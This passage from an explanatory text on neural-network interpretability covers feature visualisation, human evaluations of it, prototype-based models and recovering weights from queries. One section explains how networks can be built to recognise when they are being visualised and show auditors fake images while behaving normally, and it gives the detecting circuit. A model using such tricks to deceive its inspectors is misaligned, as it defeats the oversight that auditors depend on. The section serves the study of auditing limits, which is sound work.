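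A classifier with log-odds x₁ − x₂ has weights w = (1, −1). At (0, 0), the probability is 0.5 and the slopes are (1 − 0.5)·w = (0.5, −0.5). With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 1, the input moves to (0.5, −0.5), then to (0.67, −0.67) and (0.74, −0.74). It settles at (0.82, −0.82), where the probability is 0.84. The input stays in the direction of w because the penalty only pulls it straight back towards zero.

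### Why the bare result looks unnatural

For images, Montavon and colleagues report that the length penalty produces mostly grey pictures with a few edges and patches of colour. Optimising the response alone often produces fine-grained noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares this noise to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to change a model's output.

Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a unit's response. Suppose a unit sums 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Shifting each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the sum by 10, although nobody would notice the change. Gradient ascent moves each pixel in the direction that raises the response. That direction can differ between neighbouring pixels, so the result can look unlike a photograph, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

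Most remedies limit how much noise can raise an image's score. *SALVE* (2025) penalises differences between neighbouring pixels as well as length, and randomly transforms the image at every step. *Probing the Probes* rotates, scales and crops the image, so a pattern scores well only if it survives these changes. MACO, a method from 2023, treats the image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical photograph and adjusts only the waves' positions. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the neurons that contribute to a prediction.

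### Using a model of the data

A more direct remedy is to replace the length penalty with a density p(x), a second model that estimates how common inputs like x are:

maximise log p(class | x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, p(class | x)·p(x) equals p(x | class)·p(class), and p(class) doesn't depend on x. The prototype, which maximizes the first product, is therefore the most likely input for the class if the models of p(class | x) and p(x) are both accurate.

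The simplest density for data centred on zero is a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, for which log p(x) = −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. At the best input all slopes are zero, which gives

- with the length penalty: (1 − p)·w − 2λx = 0, so x = (1 − p)/(2λ) · w
- with the Gaussian density: (1 − p)·w − Σ⁻¹x = 0, so x = (1 − p) · Σw

where p is the class probability at that input. In the earlier example with a signal and a disturbance, the weights were also (1, −1), Σ had rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Σw was (1, 0), which is Haufe and colleagues' pattern. With this Σ, the density moves the prototype from (0.82, −0.82) to (0.40, 0), in the direction of the pattern, and the second feature drops out.

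The two directions are easier to compare at equal log-odds, say 1. The shortest input that reaches this value is (0.5, −0.5), and the most likely one is (1, 0). Both contain a signal of 1, but the shortest also contains a disturbance of −0.5, which is unrelated to the class. A disturbance of that size is common here because the standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation were 0.1, it would almost never occur, yet the length penalty would still give (0.5, −0.5) because it does not depend on the data, while the density would still give (1, 0).

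Good densities for photographs are hard to learn. An alternative is a generator g, a network that turns a list of random numbers z, called a code, into a realistic input. The search then adjusts the code:

maximise log p(class | g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

Montavon and colleagues warn that a generator can produce an unlikely input from a likely code. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, they compared prototypes made with a penalty on distance from the class average, with a density and with a generator. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only those made with the density or the generator were sharp, realistic digits, so a model's confidence in a prototype is no evidence that it is realistic.

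### How strong should the density be?

If the density is weak, the search can end at an input far from any real one, but if it fits its training data too closely, the search mostly maximises the density and the classifier has little effect. In the small example, multiplying the density term by 100 moves the prototype to about (0.005, 0). That is almost exactly the average input, as it would be for any moderate weights.

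A density can hide a fault in the model even when the density is not overfitted. The earlier linear models 3x₁ and 103x₁ − 100x₂ make the same predictions as long as x₁ = x₂. A density fitted only to data with x₁ = x₂ gives both models the same prototype, with equal features. Using the length penalty instead gives the directions (1, 0) and (0.72, −0.70), and the second direction reveals the large negative weight.

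Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend different densities for different purposes. For checking a model, a slightly underfitted density is safer, and one that only favours natural colours may be enough. For learning about a class that the model already predicts correctly, the density should be good enough to keep the prototype close to real data.

Using a generator also makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the generator and which from the network under study, as Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL*. If a generator nearly always produces birds on branches, a branch in the prototype for "bird" doesn't show that the classifier responds to branches.

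### Classes with several forms

The product function had two equally good prototypes, but a model's output for a real class usually has peaks of different heights. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for "telephone" reach 8 for smartphones and 9 for rotary phones. A search that finds the input with the highest log-odds, without a density term, returns a rotary phone even if 95% of the telephones in the data are smartphones. Adding a density term would favour the smartphone, but the prototype would then leave out rotary phones.

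Other classes vary continuously. People write the digit 1 with different slants, and a prototype with one slant doesn't show which other slants the model also classifies as a 1. Analysts can run the search from many starting points or reward differences among the resulting images. This finds more of the inputs where the output peaks, but doesn't show how the output falls off between them.

### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

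Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well feature visualisations help people predict what activates units in GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The references were either feature visualisations or photographs from a dataset, which were intended as a simple baseline.

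The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants shown a single strongly activating image chose correctly 65% of the time when it was a feature visualisation and 73% when it was a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people, and using units known for clear visualisations made no significant difference.

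This comparison may favour photographs, because the questions also used photographs. A participant could match one photograph of a dog with another without knowing whether the unit responds to the eye or the fur. Supporters of feature visualisation expected it to isolate the feature the unit responds to better than photographs do.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested that expectation. Its 323 online participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to say which copy activated the unit more. Accuracy was about 67% with feature visualisations, 66 to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%. Feature visualisations therefore helped, but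 had no advantage over the other reference images, although they had seemed best suited to this task.

Larger and newer models were no easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine models. Photographs were more helpful than feature visualisations for every model. When the questions used photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, accuracy with feature visualisations fell close to chance in both models tested. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, so knowing what activates a unit most is little help in predicting its response to less extreme images.

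Feature visualisations were significantly more helpful for a network trained to resist small adversarial changes than for the ordinary version of the same network. This fits the explanation of the noise given above, since the search presumably has fewer ways to raise the activation of such a network with invisible patterns.

### Networks that deceive the search

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with their ordinary behaviour. Suppose unit F detects feathers and unit D detects donuts. A small added classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the search. With a large constant k, three more units can be written as

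B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, B is 0 and A equals F, so A detects feathers. During the search, C is 0 and A equals D, so the search produces an image of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to swap the visualisations of all the last-layer units in Inception v1, or to replace them with a picture of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

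A second trick, which needs no classifier, adds units that are inactive on photographs but respond to the extreme activations that the search produces. In another network, this made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the accuracy. Both tricks require control of the model, so they matter most to an outside auditor who relies on feature visualisations to inspect a developer's network.

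The same worry applies in a milder form to ordinary networks. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues measured this similarity in every layer of an unmodified Inception v1, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a visualisation need not have the colours and textures of a photograph. But the middle layers respond to parts of objects, so a good visualisation of a cat should activate them much as a photograph of a cat does. The test covered only visualisations of units in the last layer, made with one method.

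### What the highest and lowest points determine

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a person could work out from a perfect search, which finds the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs and reports both values. Guessing the midpoint of these values for every other input is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the search results guarantees a smaller error, or a correct answer to whether a new input's output is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

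Knowing that the function is monotonic or convex doesn't rescue the guarantee, and with two or more inputs neither does knowing that it is linear. Take two functions of features between 0 and 1:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both f and g have their lowest value, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest value, 1, at (1, 1). But at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

The negative result for linear functions depends on the permitted inputs. If the search considers only inputs of length one, the prototypes are (0.99, 0.11) for f and (0.11, 0.99) for g, and someone who knows that the functions are linear can recover both completely. Pixel values, however, have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem's assumption suits images. For a general neural network, changing the permitted inputs wouldn't help recover the function, because it can take almost any value away from its peaks.

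This is a worst-case result, and the 82% in the first human test shows that real visualisations can carry useful information about trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs from a dataset. They add that photographs can mislead too, because a developer can manipulate which ones activate a unit most.

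### Newer methods for images

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, matches the activations of real images instead of maximising an activation. It records how strongly reference images, such as photographs of the class, activate the units in a few layers, then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages repeated patterns, because a picture with forty dog noses produces far more high "nose" activations than a photograph of a dog.

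They tested the class images on the network that produced them and on CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the share of images recognised as the intended class was:

| Images | By ResNet-50 | By CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69% |

ResNet-50 misclassified most of the MACO images, although the search had raised the score of the right class. This can happen because the search doesn't stop the scores of other classes from rising even more. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the pictures were also closer to the right class with VITAL.

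However, VITAL copies statistics from real images of the class, so some of the realism comes from those images. That puts it towards the strong-density end of Montavon and colleagues' trade-off. VITAL can still expose some faults. In one network, the neurons most relevant to "pineapple" detected collections of fruit, which Görgün and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the training photographs.

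Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the search should produce a range of typical images instead of one extreme image. Any penalty acts as a hidden density, and the most likely point under a density can be quite untypical. If 10,000 pixels vary independently around grey, the single most likely image is plain grey, but almost no image looks like that. Zhou and colleagues instead draw samples from

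q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β × activation)

where p is the distribution of natural images and β sets how strongly the activation counts. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to p by a standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the Gaussian example, with w·x as the activation, q is the original cloud of data shifted by β·Σw, which is β·(1, 0). The samples keep the natural variation in both features, so an analyst can see that x₂ varies freely while x₁ tends to be high.

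For real images, one method uses a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many steps, and pushes each step in the direction that raises the activation. Four people and two AI models judged sets of images for 100 features of the vision model DINOv3. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a concept, the people gave this method an average of 2.92 and MACO, an earlier method, 1.92.

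A shared concept can be clear but incorrect, and unlike participants in the earlier human tests, raters in this study weren't asked to predict activations. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that affect the model.

### Computing text

Text is harder to optimise because a word can't change by 0.01. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted a technique for attacking chatbots. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token would change the objective at each position. The software then tries some of the most promising replacements, runs the model on each new text and keeps the best. The objective is

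activation − λ × (average surprise per token)

where the surprise is −log of the probability that a language model gives each token after the preceding ones. This is the density term again, with a language model as the density. Because the best λ varies between neurons, the method pursues eight values at once and returns texts that range from fluent to garbled.

One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". A search for inputs that strongly activate it also found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which a scan of ordinary text would rarely turn up. But only activations above about 5 were specific to these phrases, and many unrelated texts produced activations up to that level. The search was also unreliable, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs from different random starts.

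*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) addresses the problem of poor starting points. Its method first builds several groups of short texts, mainly by adding likely next tokens, and keeps the groups separate so that variants of one text don't crowd out the rest. It then swaps tokens and gradually increases the penalty for garbled text. On features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, it consistently beat three earlier methods, including Thompson and colleagues'.

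Cardoso and colleagues also explain when computing a text is better than searching a dataset. If a topic appears in the data only in French, one can't tell from the strongest examples whether a feature responds to the topic or to the language, whereas a method that computes texts can try the topic in English. Computing texts also takes less computation for a handful of features, though a single scan of a dataset can serve thousands. *ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard test of whether methods for computing texts can activate chosen features with fluent text. Such texts can also be produced without gradients. The judge model in Tigges and colleagues' study wrote strongly activating passages from a verbal description of each neuron.

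### Images computed for brains

Neuroscientists use activation maximisation to study real neurons. Geirhos and colleagues cite three such studies from 2019, led by Walker, Bashivan and Ponce. When the search relies on a model of the neuron, the experiment has four steps:

1. Show an animal many images and record the neuron's responses.
2. Fit a model that predicts the response from the image, often using the activations of a network trained on photographs.
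3. Compute an image for which the model predicts a very strong response.
4. Show this image to the animal and measure the actual response.

The last step, measuring the real neuron's response to the computed image, provides a test that isn't available for a unit in an artificial network. The software calculates an artificial unit's activation exactly, so a high value confirms only that the search worked. A model of a neuron can be wrong, especially for an image unlike those used to fit it. A strong measured response shows that the model's prediction held for an unfamiliar image, and a weak one shows that the model was wrong. Neither result shows how the neuron responds to ordinary scenes.

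*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes earlier work in which computed images drove neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. The paper extends the approach to people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure activity across the visual system. It computes images for whole brain regions and for single voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner can distinguish. A voxel contains many neurons, so its image shows what drives their combined activity and may not be the image that most strongly drives any one of them.

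## Using real examples as prototypes

A prototype can also be a real example, which avoids the unnatural patterns that a computed input may contain. Researchers use the word for an example that summarises a dataset, one that a trained model responds to strongly, or one that forms part of a model's decision rule. The first kind can be chosen without a model, so it describes the data rather than the learned mapping.

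### Examples that summarise a dataset

The mean of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 is 6, which is not one of the numbers and isn't close to any cluster of them. The medoid is the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others. This total is 21 for the number 3, 22 for both 2 and 4, 25 for 1, and 70 for 20, so the medoid is 3. The medoid depends on how distance is measured. Squaring the distances gives the outlier more weight and moves the medoid to 4.

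For patient records, the mean may combine values that no patient could have, such as 0.4 pregnancies. The medoid is an actual patient.

But someone who sees only the medoid would never suspect that the data contain a 20. A method called MMD-critic therefore selects two lists: prototypes, which represent the data well, and criticisms, which are data points that the prototypes represent badly. It needs a function k that measures similarity. One option is k(x, y) = 2^(−|x − y|), which is 1 for identical numbers and halves with each unit of distance. To choose m prototypes from n data points, the method maximises

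(2/(n·m)) · Σ k(data point, prototype) − (1/m²) · Σ k(prototype, prototype)

The first sum covers every pair of a data point and a prototype, and rewards prototypes in crowded regions. The second sum covers every pair of prototypes, including each with itself, and penalises near-duplicates. Maximising this score minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two sets of points.

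With one prototype, the score is −0.10 for 3, −0.25 for 1 and 4, and −0.60 for 20. The number 2 scores almost as high as 3, which is best only because it is slightly closer to 20.

To find criticisms, the method computes a gap for each remaining point x:

gap = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

With 3 as the only prototype, the gap is 0.20 for 20, 0.125 for 1, −0.05 for 2 and −0.125 for 4. The number 20 has the largest absolute gap, so it becomes the criticism. An expert then has to decide whether it is a rare case or a typing error.

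None of these calculations involved a model, so two models that make opposite predictions for the same patients would get the same prototypes and criticisms. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note in their survey, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, that most methods for selecting prototypes work this way. They also discuss bringing the model into the search for similar examples by measuring distances between activations instead of inputs.

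Distances between activations can differ greatly from distances between inputs. In the earlier network that multiplies two numbers, the two hidden units compute (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². The inputs (1, 2) and (−1, −2) are 4.5 apart, but both produce the activations (9, 1), so the distance between their activations is zero. The inputs (1, 2) and (1, 1) are only 1 apart, but their activations, (9, 1) and (4, 0), are 5.1 apart. A medoid computed from activations would summarise the data as this network represents them.

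### Examples that activate a model most strongly

The simplest way to find prototypes for a trained model is to run it on every example in a dataset, record a class score or a unit's activation, and look at the examples with the highest values. This is activation maximisation restricted to the examples in the dataset.

The result depends on the dataset. Suppose a unit in a language model adds 1 to its activation if a sentence mentions sport and another 1 if the sentence contains a number. In a collection of match reports, every sentence mentions sport, so the top examples are the ones with numbers and the unit looks like a number detector. In a collection of company accounts, every sentence contains a number, so the top examples are the ones about sponsoring a football club and the same unit looks like a sport detector.

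Both readings are partly right, but an analyst who searched only one collection would have no sign that anything was missing. Researchers who studied the language model BERT called this an interpretability illusion. Searching several collections reduces the risk. Looking at examples with medium activations also helps, because the strongest examples are a poor guide to a unit's ordinary responses, as Zimmermann and colleagues found for image models. The analyst can check a reading more directly by editing the examples, for instance by deleting the numbers, and measuring the activation again.

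### ProtoPNet

Some networks make their predictions by comparing an input with stored prototypes. The best-known is ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019 that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how it works:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of cells, such as 7 by 7, with a list of numbers for each cell.
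2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The prototype layer computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity.
3. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, wherever in the photograph it occurs.
4. The last layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

The similarity is

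log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the value finite. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2. Squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 10 score 2.4, 0.7 and 0.1.

Suppose that each bird species has one prototype for the head and one for the wing, all with weight 1. If a photograph scores 2.4 and 0.7 on the cardinal prototypes and 0.7 and 0.1 on the tanager prototypes, the totals are 3.1 and 0.8, so the network answers "cardinal". The explanation consists of these sums, with a picture attached to each term.

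The pictures come from a step called projection. Training first adjusts the prototypes freely, pulling cells towards prototypes of their own class and pushing them away from those of other classes. At this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers, and there may be no image that produces it. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of its class. Training then adjusts the last layer again, because the prototypes have moved.

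After projection, each prototype is exactly the list that the network computes for one cell of a known photograph. However, the matching patch that the software displays may not contain everything that matters. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, that a cell in a deep network can depend on pixels far outside that patch.

In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) also distinguish the comparison with prototypes, which is faithful by design, from the picture of a prototype, which may not be. One can test a picture by deleting the highlighted pixels and checking whether the similarity falls. They warn that the test needs care when a part occurs more than once. If a prototype stands for a car tyre, hiding one tyre barely lowers the similarity because another tyre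 still matches.

Later networks change parts of this design. ProtoTree places the prototypes at the branches of a decision tree. ProtoPool lets several classes share a prototype, which reduces the number of prototypes. PIP-Net treats each number in a cell as the degree to which one prototype is present, instead of storing prototype lists. It also learns to give the same result for two altered copies of an image.

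### When the network and people disagree about similarity

A ProtoPNet explanation works only if people can see the resemblance the network computes. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment in which Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) compressed images or added noise too faint for people to notice. ProtoPNet gave the altered images much lower similarity scores. Training on altered images made the scores more stable but reduced accuracy.

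Training only requires photographs to be closer to prototypes of the right class than to prototypes of other classes, so they need not resemble those prototypes in a way that people would recognise. Suppose a photograph of a cardinal has a squared distance of 50 from the cardinal prototype and 80 from the tanager prototype. The similarities are 0.020 and 0.012, so the network correctly classifies the photograph as a cardinal, although neither prototype is a good match.

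Even when the resemblance is obvious, people may misjudge which shared feature the model responds to. Poché and colleagues give the example of two red, round objects. A person might assume that colour makes them similar, while the model responds to shape.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, tested six part-prototype networks with online participants. They also tested ACE, which groups similar image segments from a dataset but doesn't classify anything. The images showed birds, cars, and members of the cat and dog families. Participants had to pass a qualification test, and each batch of ten questions contained two with known answers to catch careless replies.

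In one experiment, participants saw pairs of prototypes from different methods and judged which marked a relevant part of the object. In another, they saw two pairs of images, each pair showing a prototype and the region that the network had matched to it, and judged in which pairs the marked regions were similar. They could answer "both" or "none" in either experiment. In a third, they saw the ten prototypes that best matched an image and had to guess the class the network predicted.

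| Method | Prototype marks a relevant part | Prototype and matched region look similar | Participants guess the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| ACE | 53% | 31% | not tested |

Participants accepted almost all of TesNet's prototypes but found fewer than half of its matches similar. The similarity figures may be somewhat low because a participant could pick only the better of two acceptable pairs, but the same applies to the relevance figures, which are much higher.

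Participants could score highly in the last column despite the low similarity because the task didn't require them to see any resemblance. Each prototype was shown with its class number and a confidence value, so they could choose the class that appeared most often near the top. Davoodi and colleagues also left out images for which the ten best prototypes alone did not reproduce the network's answer. The 96% therefore shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's addition. In an earlier study that Nauta and Seifert describe, participants predicted only 43% of ProtoTree's answers when the network was right and 33% when it was wrong.

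ProtoPool did badly because its prototypes belong to several classes and because it uses so many. Its ten best prototypes gave the same answer as the full set for only 12% of bird images, and 100 of its 202 prototypes did so for 39%. Its low scores may also have another cause, since it reached only 50% accuracy on cars while the other classifiers reached at least 70%.

Using fewer prototypes makes a model easier to understand as a whole, but can make the matches worse. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet to classify the cats and dogs with one prototype for each of the seven classes. It was about 88% accurate, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. A prototype can be closer to foxes than to wolves without looking like every fox.

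### How many prototypes a prediction involves

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four image datasets, using 22 automatic measures instead of human judges. The table shows their results for photographs of 200 bird species. The last column counts the prototypes whose similarity to an image is more than a tenth of the highest similarity for that image.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes active per image |
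|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74% | 858 | 68 |

An explanation that shows a handful of ProtoPNet's prototypes thus leaves out more than a thousand others with some similarity to the image. Even so, Davoodi and colleagues found that a few prototypes are usually enough to reproduce ProtoPNet's answer. Most weights in the model's last layer are zero, so a weak match typically adds a little to one class and seldom changes which class scores highest. The omitted prototypes matter more when two classes have nearly equal scores.

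PIP-Net also had the most stable prototypes when Schlinge and colleagues changed the brightness, added noise or compressed the images, as expected, since its training includes similar changes. But in all three models, a prototype tended to cover several parts of the birds. Its meaning often seemed clear in a single photograph but no longer made sense when they looked at the training photograph that best matched the prototype.

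Some prototypes represent the background. ProtoPNet has a pruning step meant to remove them, but on the bird images it removed only about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes. Accuracy fell by one percentage point. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that background prototypes contribute to the predictions, but the evidence is weak because the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs. All three models were also 5 to 10% less accurate than in their original papers, partly because Schlinge and colleagues used smaller prototypes or coarser grids. Better-trained models might have clearer prototypes.

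### Prototypes in medical imaging

A radiologist might find it natural to compare a scan with earlier cases, and prototypes have become popular in medical imaging. Le and colleagues found 486 studies up to November 2026 and analysed 101 in detail. Only 26 of the 101 explain predictions by showing image parts or whole cases. In most of the others, a prototype is a list of numbers that nobody looks at, such as the average activations of a class, and some models discard their prototypes after training. New methods are overrepresented among the 101 studies compared with routine applications, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

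Of the 26 studies that show examples, four test whether the explanations are faithful. Le and colleagues recommend checking several links separately:

- If the model also has a route to its answer that bypasses the prototypes, how much does the answer change without the prototypes?
- Does a prototype's similarity fall when someone removes the highlighted region?
- Does the prediction change when someone removes the prototype?
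- Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
- Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

A prototype can pass one test and fail another. For example, it may respond to the highlighted region but have a weight of zero, so removing it doesn't change the model's output. None of the 26 studies answers all five questions.

Only one of these studies compares clinicians' decisions with and without explanations. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the predictions of a network based on ProtoPNet, and finally with its explanations as well. The predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanations made the clinicians more confident but did not significantly reduce the error further, and some clinicians did worse. Ten people are too few to rule out a small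 benefit, but the increase in confidence without an increase in accuracy is a reason for caution.

Prototypes may be more useful for finding faults. A network can learn to rely on text markers in X-rays or coloured patches stuck to the skin, and a prototype that shows one of these makes the fault visible. One study in the survey applied PIP-Net to bone X-rays and skin images, and clinicians could switch off a faulty prototype by setting its weights to zero. An attribution might reveal the same marker or patch, but it wouldn't give them a part of the model to switch off.

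### Prototype language models

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, apply the idea to text with a design called PRISM. A transformer ends with a list of numbers z for the current position, and a weight matrix W turns z into a score for every possible next token. PRISM compares z with a bank of learned prototypes p₁, p₂ and so on, keeps the few with the highest cosine similarity (for example, 16 of 1,024), and uses the similarities a₁, a₂ and so on as weights:

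z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

The residual r is the part the prototypes don't account for. Multiplying both sides by W splits each token's score into one contribution from each prototype and one from the residual. In a model trained on children's stories, the text "it can be fixed with a little" activated a prototype for common phrases, which raised the score of "bit", and another for practical actions, which raised the score of "help".

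PRISM has no projection step. Ley and colleagues argue that many words could usually come next at a given position in a text but only one does, so a single example would represent the position badly. Their prototypes are more like the centres of clusters, and training keeps them close to real positions in the text. The researchers interpret a prototype by looking at the tokens it favours and the training texts that activate it most strongly, so the interpretation can depend on the collection of texts, as it can for any unit.

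The prototypes also have a different role than in ProtoPNet, where replacing them would change the predictions. Replacing PRISM's prototypes after training would only change how one divides the predictions up, because r is defined as the remainder and the right-hand side therefore always adds up to z. If z = (3, 1), for example, the prototype (3, 0) has a similarity of 0.95 and contributes (2.85, 0), which leaves a residual of (0.15, 1). The prototype (0, 3) would contribute (0, 0.95) and leave (3, 0.05), and the prediction would be the same.

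The division is thus informative only if the prototypes account for much of the prediction. In the model trained on stories, removing the prototypes' contributions raised the loss from 1.25 to 9.33, while removing the residual instead raised it to 1.89. The prototypes account for most of the prediction, but the residual also matters, so an explanation without it is incomplete.

Training that pulls prototypes towards real text made them much easier to read. It raised the average similarity between a prototype and the closest position in the text from 0.18 to 0.99, while the loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. For a sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without this training, whereas the top prototype with it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter".

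Larger versions, with up to 1.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of the same size on standard tests or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. Even these versions are small compared with commercial models. Ley and colleagues also report that switching off selected prototypes can remove an unwanted behaviour without retraining.

Adding prototypes to an ordinary model that had already learned to write stories left the loss about the same. But the average similarity to real text reached only 0.47, about half that of the model trained with prototypes from the start.

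## What each category implies about the other two

Knowing all of a model's parameters is enough, in principle, to work out both its responses to inputs and its prototypes. A large enough set of responses reveals a good deal about the parameters and prototypes, but prototypes reveal very little about the parameters or responses.

### From parameters to responses

The parameters and architecture determine the output for every input, and therefore every response and every computed prototype, but these still have to be calculated. A model with 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10³⁰, so nobody could list all its outputs or find the highest one by checking each input. Shortcuts such as the eigenvectors of a quadratic layer exist only for particular architectures.

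It is also possible to calculate a model's output without understanding how the model produces it. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the long list of machine instructions that a computer runs. The list is complete, but programmers can't follow it until they work out what the stored values stand for.

Biologists mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024, *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*). An analyst with a parameter file has a similar problem, but can at least calculate from the file alone what the network will do next.

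### From responses to parameters

Going the other way is harder, but Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that it is often possible to recover a network's weights from its outputs, which researchers had widely assumed nobody could do. Their method relies on the fact that each ReLU unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on. The network is therefore linear within each region of inputs where the same units are on, and its slopes change at the boundaries between regions.

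The earlier network with two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), has four such regions:

| Region | Units that are on | Slopes of the output |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ | both | (1, 0) |
| x₂ > 0 and x₁ < x₂ | ReLU(x₂) | (0, 1) |
| x₂ < 0 and x₁ > x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (1, −1) |
| x₂ < 0 and x₁ < x₂ | neither | (0, 0) |

Someone who can only query the network doesn't see the middle column, but can measure the slopes and find the lines where they change. One of these lines is x₁ = x₂, so some unit has incoming weights in the ratio 1 to −1. Crossing the line changes the slopes by (1, −1), which is the unit's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. The line doesn't show which side the unit is active on. The slopes of (0, 0) in the last region determine the side, because they are possible only if both units are off there.

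In a deeper network, the boundary of a first-layer unit is still straight. The boundary of a later unit bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one, because the earlier unit switches on or off there and changes what reaches the later unit. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm uses these bends:

1. Query the network along long random lines, and narrow down the points where the slopes change.
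2. Find more boundary points close to each of these points, and fit a flat surface through them.
3. Check whether the boundary stays flat far away. If it does, it belongs to a first-layer unit, and its equation gives that unit's weights and bias up to a scale and a sign.
4. Follow the remaining boundaries until they cross known ones. The size of each bend gives the weight between the two units, and the results also settle the missing signs.
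5. Repeat step 4 for each deeper layer.

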